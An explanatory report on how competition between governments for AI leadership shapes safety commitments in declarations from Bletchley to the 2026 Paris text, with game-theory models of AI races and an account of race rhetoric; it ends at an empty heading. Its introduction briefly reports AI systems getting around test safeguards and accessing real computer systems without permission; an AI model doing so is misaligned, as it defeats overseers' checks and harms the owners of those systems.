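# How competition between governments for AI leadership shapes safety commitments in international declarations

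## What the declarations are and who is competing

Since November 2023, governments have issued a series of joint declarations on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them at international summits. Heads of government and ministers use them to set out what they hope advanced AI will do for their countries, what harm they fear from it, and how they plan to respond. The same governments compete to build, sell and use the technology, with the United States and China well ahead of the rest. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, and later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In autumn 2026, smaller groups of governments published two further texts, after AI systems had got around test safeguards and gained access to real computer systems without permission.

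### Declarations and treaties

A political declaration is a joint text that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. A leader adds the country's name without a vote in parliament, and a government that later ignores the text faces no penalty beyond criticism. A treaty binds a state only after negotiators settle the wording, the government signs it and, in most countries, a parliament or another national body ratifies it. The other parties can then hold the state to its commitments under international law.

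The wording usually shows whether an international document is legally binding. In treaties, the parties "shall" do something, while in declarations, participants affirm, recognise or resolve. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also describes some of the frameworks it mentions as "voluntary and non-binding".

A binding commitment is one that the law requires a state or company to keep. The European Union's AI Act imposes many on companies, but these can still change. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect in August 2026.

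Governments have practical reasons to prefer declarations to treaties, even though declarations are weaker. A declaration can be ready for the day of a summit, whereas a treaty can take years. Declarations can also include companies, which do not normally become parties to treaties. Nine AI firms endorsed the Paris text of November 2026 alongside nine governments. A signature still appears to carry some weight, because the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025 (DW, 2025) and would otherwise have had little reason to refuse.

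### Frontier AI and safety commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at the first summit defined it more fully in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Their definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm.

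The word "today's" matters because it makes a promise about frontier AI apply to much stronger systems each year, even though the wording stays the same. In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly the year before published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The panel found that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, had risen from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Models that were at the frontier during the Bletchley summit are now far behind it.

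A safety commitment is a promise to test, limit, report on or halt AI systems in order to prevent serious harm. Many statements about safety do not qualify, such as governments' warnings that AI could cause catastrophic harm or their calls for companies to accept mandatory testing, because the governments do not promise to do anything themselves. The developers who signed in Paris in November 2026 did make a commitment when they promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training.

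Governments that promise testing also need people who can do it. Several have created AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that examine advanced models. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre works by agreement with developers. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, following earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Few countries have anything comparable. The United Nations panel found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

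### The main texts

Six declarations matter most for the relationship between competition and safety. Published counts of their endorsers disagree, partly because some countries joined late. New Zealand, for instance, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. The numbers below therefore come from lists on government websites.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. The summit often causes confusion because it had two endorsement lists. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement, as the Australian government noted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*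 (2024). The table gives the leaders' text.

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) names France and India as co-chairs of the February 2025 Paris summit, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the list of signatories. The two texts from autumn 2026 are *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in the Government of the Netherlands' copy. The Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president head the signatories of the *Call*.

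| Text | Date | Host or initiator | Endorsers | List and its date | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU at the summit; 29 and the EU since October 2024 | UK government, updated 13 February 2025 | Both |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 countries and the EU | UK government, 21 May 2024 | US only |
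| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Prime Minister of Canada, 2025 | China only |
| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | India | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Embassy of India in Belgrade, undated | Both |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission | President of Finland, 21 September 2026 | Neither |
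| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | France | 9 governments and 9 companies | Government of the Netherlands, 10 November 2026 | Neither |

The Call remains open to more leaders, so its number may grow. The others vary widely in breadth, meaning how many states sign a text. A table of signatures cannot measure depth, which is how much a text demands of those states. New Delhi, the broadest of the six, lists fewer than half as many countries as belong to the United Nations. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major talks on AI governance.

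### What governments mean by leading

AI leadership means being ahead in models, chips, computing power, adoption or standard-setting. Governments weigh these differently, and calling the competition a "race" tends to obscure how much their priorities differ.

American officials talk mostly about adoption, growth and supply chains. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the White House adviser Katie Strickland stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. In late June the State Department had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths among partner countries. China's leaders also promote the use of AI, and at a conference in Shanghai that July, China's planning agency released a collection of successful applications from more than 20 countries.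 China's leaders also want a central place in international AI institutions. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would tentatively be based in Shanghai.

Mid-sized countries often aim to avoid depending on either of them. In November 2025 two officials of the Paris Peace Forum joined a call, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, for such countries to develop advanced models together. The call warned that those unable to build their own would face a choice "between dependence and weakness". The Gulf states use their energy and capital to attract developers, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

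A country can also be important to the AI supply chain without building leading models. At several steps in making advanced AI, a single provider holds 80% or more of the world market. The United Nations panel names ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC in East Asia, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them.

### How concentrated the field is

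Computing power, or compute, is the easiest form of AI leadership to measure. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment paper put the year's worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion, including about $670 billion from the biggest American technology companies. Developers train frontier models on AI supercomputers, which are clusters of thousands of specialised chips working together. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%.

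These are estimates from partial data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gave the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025. In *GPU Clusters*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025, though it believes the overall distribution is broadly representative. It has since retired the database. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the database's Chinese figures as a lower bound, because it includes only verified systems and outsiders can see little of China's infrastructure.

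Other ways of counting give China a lower share. By October 2026, Epoch AI was using customs records to track the chips themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of China's chips are weaker models, partly because of export controls.

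China's share is even lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which may be a serious omission, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise the share to perhaps 7 or 8%. China's share is uncertain by a factor of two or three, but all of these methods put it far below the American share.

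The United States leads China by much less in models than in compute. According to the United Nations panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. That is fewer than two American models for each Chinese one, compared with the panel's ratio of five to one for compute. The model count is crude because it treats minor and major releases alike. Still, it helps to explain why officials in Washington can regard China as a close rival while officials in Beijing worry about a shortage of chips.

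Governments own little of this capacity. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models counted by the United Nations panel, which points out that many decisions about safeguards and release therefore rest with those firms. A government that promises safe frontier AI at a summit is largely promising how companies will behave, and it may also be counting on those companies to keep it ahead of its rivals.

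### The question

The United States and China hold about 90% of the compute in the panel's count. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but neither was on the published lists for the two texts of autumn 2026. The governments on those lists are from countries that share the remaining compute. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the November declaration, although the United States did not.

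Competition between governments could weaken the safety commitments in these declarations in several ways. A government may hold back from a promise because it expects its competitors to carry on regardless. A leader who has told voters that the country must win a race may find it awkward to endorse limits on those competing in it. Hosts who want investment have a reason to keep the wording friendly to investors, and a government that dislikes a text can stay away or set up its own forum. But a vague declaration might have a simpler explanation. Eighty-seven countries with little in common would struggle to agree on anything demanding, even if none of them cared who led in AI.

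## Why a race rewards less safety: the game theory

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a government has good reason to refuse to make a safety commitment because it expects its competitors to race anyway. Most of the work on AI races looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own, though the result can still be bad for all of them.

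### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

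A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at full enmity it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

A team that trims its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which is worth more to it if it hates losing, but its AI also becomes a little more likely to fail. The team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n among n equally placed teams. Each extra competitor therefore weakens a team's reason to be careful. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity (how much teams hate losing) and μ is the range of possible capability, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking.

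When μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, the risk is 60%. Halving the enmity among those five lowers it to 20%.

Knowledge can also raise the risk. For the two teams that were perfectly safe when neither knew its own or the other's capability, the same formulas give a 33% risk once each knows its own, and 42% once each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

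There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team is unlikely to win by taking risks. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capability than if each knows only its own.

The result about knowledge also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck can affect who wins. When the states can see each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory very likely. Ignorance can also do harm, and Emery-Xu and colleagues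 cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

A promise to share information about AI risks could therefore help or harm. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a laboratory that warns others about a dangerous capability and so reveals how far its research has got. Some rivals respond by speeding up. But if the laboratory reports only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident.

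### Two states and one choice

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing AI only with full precautions, so one state still wins even if both pause. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If C is 3, catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A racer beats a pausing rival 80% of the time, while two states that make the same choice each win half the time.

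| A state's own choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| Race | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

The lone racer's payoff, for example, is 0.68 because it wins 80% of the time and 85% of those wins are safe. The remaining wins, 12% of all cases, end in catastrophe.

If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice as long as C is below 1.5, but if the rival races, that threshold rises to 7.5. It is so much higher because the rival's racing already creates most of the danger. Joining the race raises the probability of catastrophe only from 12% to 15%, while it raises the chance of a safe win from 20% to 42.5%.

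When C is below 1.5, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both would still be better off if neither raced, since mutual pausing is worth 0.5 and mutual racing at most 0.425, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state does better by doing what the other does, and both prefer pausing together to racing together. This is a trust game, also called a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game. When C is above 7.5, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

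A political declaration carries no penalty, so it does not change the payoffs in the table. It can only change what each government expects the other to do. That does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a government does better by racing even if it fully believes its rival's promise to pause. The payoffs themselves have to change, and enforcement can change them with a small penalty. If C is 1, a lone racer gains only 0.06 over mutual pausing, so a penalty slightly above 0.06 would be enough to keep two pausing states from breaking their agreement.

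In the trust game, a government's promise to pause can change its rival's behaviour even if the rival is far from certain that the promise will be kept. If C is 2, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to pause, and this threshold falls to 26% if C is 4.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the cost, C, and these estimates may differ. Suppose one government puts C at 1 and the other at 4. The less worried government races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one races because it expects that. Joint statements about danger might help even when they contain no safety commitment, since each government can learn from them how seriously the other takes the risk. But an unworried government also gains from sounding worried, because its rival may then pause. At a C of 1, it gets 0.56 by racing against a pausing rival and 0.275 by racing against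 another racer.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

The disagreement about AI races is largely about how high C is compared with the prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for the prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that does more of it loses ground, so all states drift towards the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, which amounts to assuming that C is zero and therefore that racing wins. The argument for leaving catastrophe out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from AI itself lies in the future. Officials may well think this way, but a model that assumes C is zero can't be used to test whether they are right to.

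In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the main assumption behind racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks, is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would mean facing something capable of defeating a superpower. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people running it enormous power at home. The assumption that makes the prize so large also makes C large, so they conclude that the race is a trust game.

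In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state it overtakes gets 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They don't expect much from public promises alone, because a government that breaks one loses credibility, which matters little to leaders who believe the state's survival is at stake. They put more hope in verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

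Another of their examples shows how fear can lead a government to race. In it, the US government believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build ASI, an outcome it considers just as ruinous as losing control. It therefore decides to build. The decision would reverse if the 20% fell below 10%, which a credible Chinese promise not to build ASI might achieve.

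According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, the race becomes a trust game once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The post assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds ASI and neither side gains anything. In the two-state example, lowering only that payoff, from 0.5 to 0, raises the C at which the prisoner's dilemma ends from 1.5 to about 5.7. An agreement to develop AI carefully is therefore easier to sustain than an agreement not to develop it.

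*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Each country estimates how much accelerating alone would improve its chance of arriving first, and multiplies that by how much better it is to come first than second. If the result is greater than the shared harm from the added danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, they are in a trust game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, reaches a compatible result in a series of games, where adding shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

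The analysis so far treats the race as a single decision, but real governments can watch each other and respond. In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development also earns more during that time, particularly if AGI is likely to take a long time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own pace. Fudenberg and Koh have firms in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The results follow the same pattern as the two-state example. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing (keeping capability in line with safety) can both be equilibria. When it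 is high, unrestricted racing is no longer an equilibrium.

At intermediate levels of perceived risk, the threat of a race deters both sides from breaking away. That threat works only if each side would notice the other breaking away in time to respond. A competitor that can hide its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, so secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Openness can't sustain pacing when the perceived risk is low, because each side then prefers to race anyway.

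### When one side is ahead

The United States and China are not equally placed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model where two states each choose whether to race towards ASI or pause. The result depends on the capability gap between them, the advantage of winning (from 0 to 1), the harm from uncontrolled ASI and a measure of technological uncertainty. If there is no gap, the winner's advantage is 1 and a lone racer wins 80% of the time, the model's formulas give the same thresholds of 1.5 and 7.5.

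They describe four strategic "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would be too damaging. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing alone. With uncertainty at 0.1, their formulas then put the two states in Subversion when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

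A smaller prize makes restraint easier. For equally capable states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers one threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from about 8.9 to 5.9. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. This variable measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides who wins. Roussel and colleagues present it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, but that doesn't match their equations, in which somebody always wins.

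They set the risk from racing at 15%, citing surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% likelihood of extremely bad outcomes. This is a judgement based on opinions, and the results depend heavily on it. If the risk in the two-state example were 5%, the thresholds would rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to 6.5 and 27.5. A government would then have to think catastrophe more than six times as bad as winning is good before it could be persuaded to accept a mutual pause.

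Roussel and colleagues list other limits of the model. It has only two states, each chooses once, and neither can continue development while putting more effort into safety, which is what most declarations ask for. The harm from a catastrophe is also fixed in the model, whereas real governments act on their beliefs about it. The researchers argue that those beliefs are moving towards caution and cite the Bletchley Declaration as evidence, but it is weak evidence because a government gives up little by signing. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

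Researchers disagree about whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. Roussel and colleagues found that competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they have learned how to make a technology safer, and their answer depends on how hostile the rivals are. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will use it despite the danger, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. In this model, keeping a capable and hostile rival slightly behind could be worse than letting it catch up.

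According to the same paper, the joint safety research that governments promise can lose some or all of its benefit when states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, because making those versions safer encourages states to deploy them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a more direct approach, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances the pact needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

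### Where the models may be wrong

There is little direct evidence that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how careful players were, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected it to make them more careful.

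In analyses not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, which fits the worry about laggards. But the players were individuals who could hurt only themselves, so these results can't show how people respond to a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

Every two-state model also represents a government as one person with one set of preferences. But a president may want a success before the next election, and a ministry may want something different from the president. Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments steer their countries' developers, although private firms produce nearly all notable AI models, so a government could sincerely want to pause and be unable to make those firms stop.

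*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they put into research would lengthen that to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The scenario is illustrative, not an estimate, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the figures themselves. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit disappears.

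Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord includes no speed limit or penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. By the same reasoning, an international promise to test models could make each model safer without reducing the pressure to hurry.

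The value of winning is also disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition for AGI could lower safety standards, but they also report doubts that the winner would dominate. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Abraham and colleagues add that a country arriving second might benefit from the leader's work, perhaps enough to make finishing second better than finishing first. Governments that believed this would see less to gain from racing, even if they thought the risks were no greater. Whether governments are actually racing for such a prize is a separate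 question.

Finally, the models assume that precautions slow a developer down. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls development, and that speed may not raise the risk as the models assume. The prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on precautions slowing a state down. In the two-state example, even if a state lost only the prize in a catastrophe, a racer would have to beat a pausing rival at least 59% of the time for racing to be worthwhile. If both had an equal chance of winning, pausing would always be the better choice, and neither government would need a promise from the other.

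## The race as political language, and whether it fits the facts

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. It usually combines the claims that states compete over AI, that the competition has one finish line, and that safety rules make a country lose its lead. Each could be true without the others. A government that believes only that states compete can still promise to test or limit its models. If it also believes that the first country to finish will gain a lasting advantage, and that precautions would slow it down, it has a reason to refuse.

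### How governments came to speak of a race

Leaders in China and the United States have described AI in competitive terms for years. China adopted a national AI plan in 2017. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should take the high ground in core AI technologies, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this competitive view has taken over debates about AI rules since 2022, especially in the United States.

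American politicians of both parties took up the language of a race. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In a January 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that President Biden's senior officials privately weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. In his farewell address that month, Biden called for safeguards and demanded that America, not China, lead.

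AI companies used the same language when they asked for lighter regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies' interest in the outcome gave them a motive to exaggerate, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

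### The national plans of 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Three senior officials wrote in the introduction that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and must win it, as it won the space race. They expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad "economic and military benefits". The same sentence on the plan's official website has "security" instead of "military".

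Much of the plan aims to remove regulation. It recommends repealing federal rules that hinder AI and limiting some funding for states whose AI laws would make the money less effective. The White House complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It told American diplomats to push for approaches that favour innovation.

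But the same plan includes a good deal of safety work, so the officials who wrote it did not think that every safety rule would lose them the race. It acknowledges that even experts often can't explain why a frontier model produced a particular output, and it proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks. It would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

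China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) came out in the same month and contains no race language. It calls AI an "international public good" and asks for "global solidarity". One of its 13 points covers safety and proposes risk assessments, a testing system and sharing information about threats. Chinese government departments issued another plan in July 2026 that also focused on cooperation and promised to help narrow the global AI divide, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

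These documents make the two governments look more different than they are. The American plan is a domestic strategy with a chapter on diplomacy, while the Chinese plan was written for a foreign audience. At home, Chinese leaders speak more competitively. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers.

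China's cooperative language also serves its interests, because China cannot buy the best chips and has much to gain from open access. The foreign ministry's plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations had accused "a certain developed country" of creating such barriers to hold others back.

European governments mostly speak as competitors who are behind. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) says the race for leadership is "far from over". Two months earlier, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit that leadership was "still up for grabs", according to ECFR's *Back to the future*. The Commission counts the AI Act's common safety rules among Europe's strengths, but also promises to make compliance easier.

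The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology adviser Matt Clifford, opens by warning that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. It recommends building national champions, partly so that Britain can influence the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. In this account of the race, a country without leading companies has little say over how safe AI will be.

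### The case for the race view

People who hold this view expect AI to improve intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning. Abiri, who disagrees with them, sets out their reasons for expecting an early lead to last. Frontier AI requires data centres that few can afford, and OpenAI has estimated that a single very large one could cost $100 billion. Export controls keep the best chips away from rivals. Customers who have built their software around one company's models find it expensive to switch. Some also draw on an older argument by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

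Those who describe AI development as a race also care about who leads. OpenAI told the Trump administration that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance gave European governments a similar warning about authoritarian regimes. If advanced AI makes surveillance and propaganda much more effective, an authoritarian government's lead could be hard to reverse.

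Another argument is that restraint by one country alone helps its rivals. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained in January 2025 that Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. This argument does not depend on dismissing the risks, since Amodei believed that AI would pose grave dangers within a few years.

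Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024 and argued that a lead is itself good for safety. He reasoned that a country a year ahead can spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first, while a country a month ahead cannot. He also argued that a lead would let the United States negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack preemptively to stop the United States from finishing first. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe, and they see little sign of that. The White House plan includes research on controlling AI, which is some evidence that Washington would, but the plan doesn't promise to slow down if that research falls behind.

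### The case against it

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

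Rendall and colleagues, who quote this judgement, largely agree. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. In earlier cases, groups with inside knowledge and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. Their main worry is that belief in a race could start one. China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but it might feel forced to if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

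Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer, not whether "race" is the right word. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight could remove. Governments that accept this belief postpone or weaken rules until they have an unassailable lead. This makes sense only if the lead will last, if rules slow developers down enough to matter, and if arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and calls the result "mutually assured deregulation" because each country's haste puts all of them at risk.

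Abiri also blames race thinking for weak international texts. American officials reject a global pause or strict limits because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore them, while Beijing opposes any framework that might hold back its own progress. The result is texts like the Bletchley Declaration, in which Abiri finds only one binding commitment, a promise to meet again, though even that was political and had no legal force. The officials' stated reasons are good evidence that rivalry rules out strict limits, but weaker evidence that it explains every vague sentence in a text with dozens of signatories.

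### States do compete

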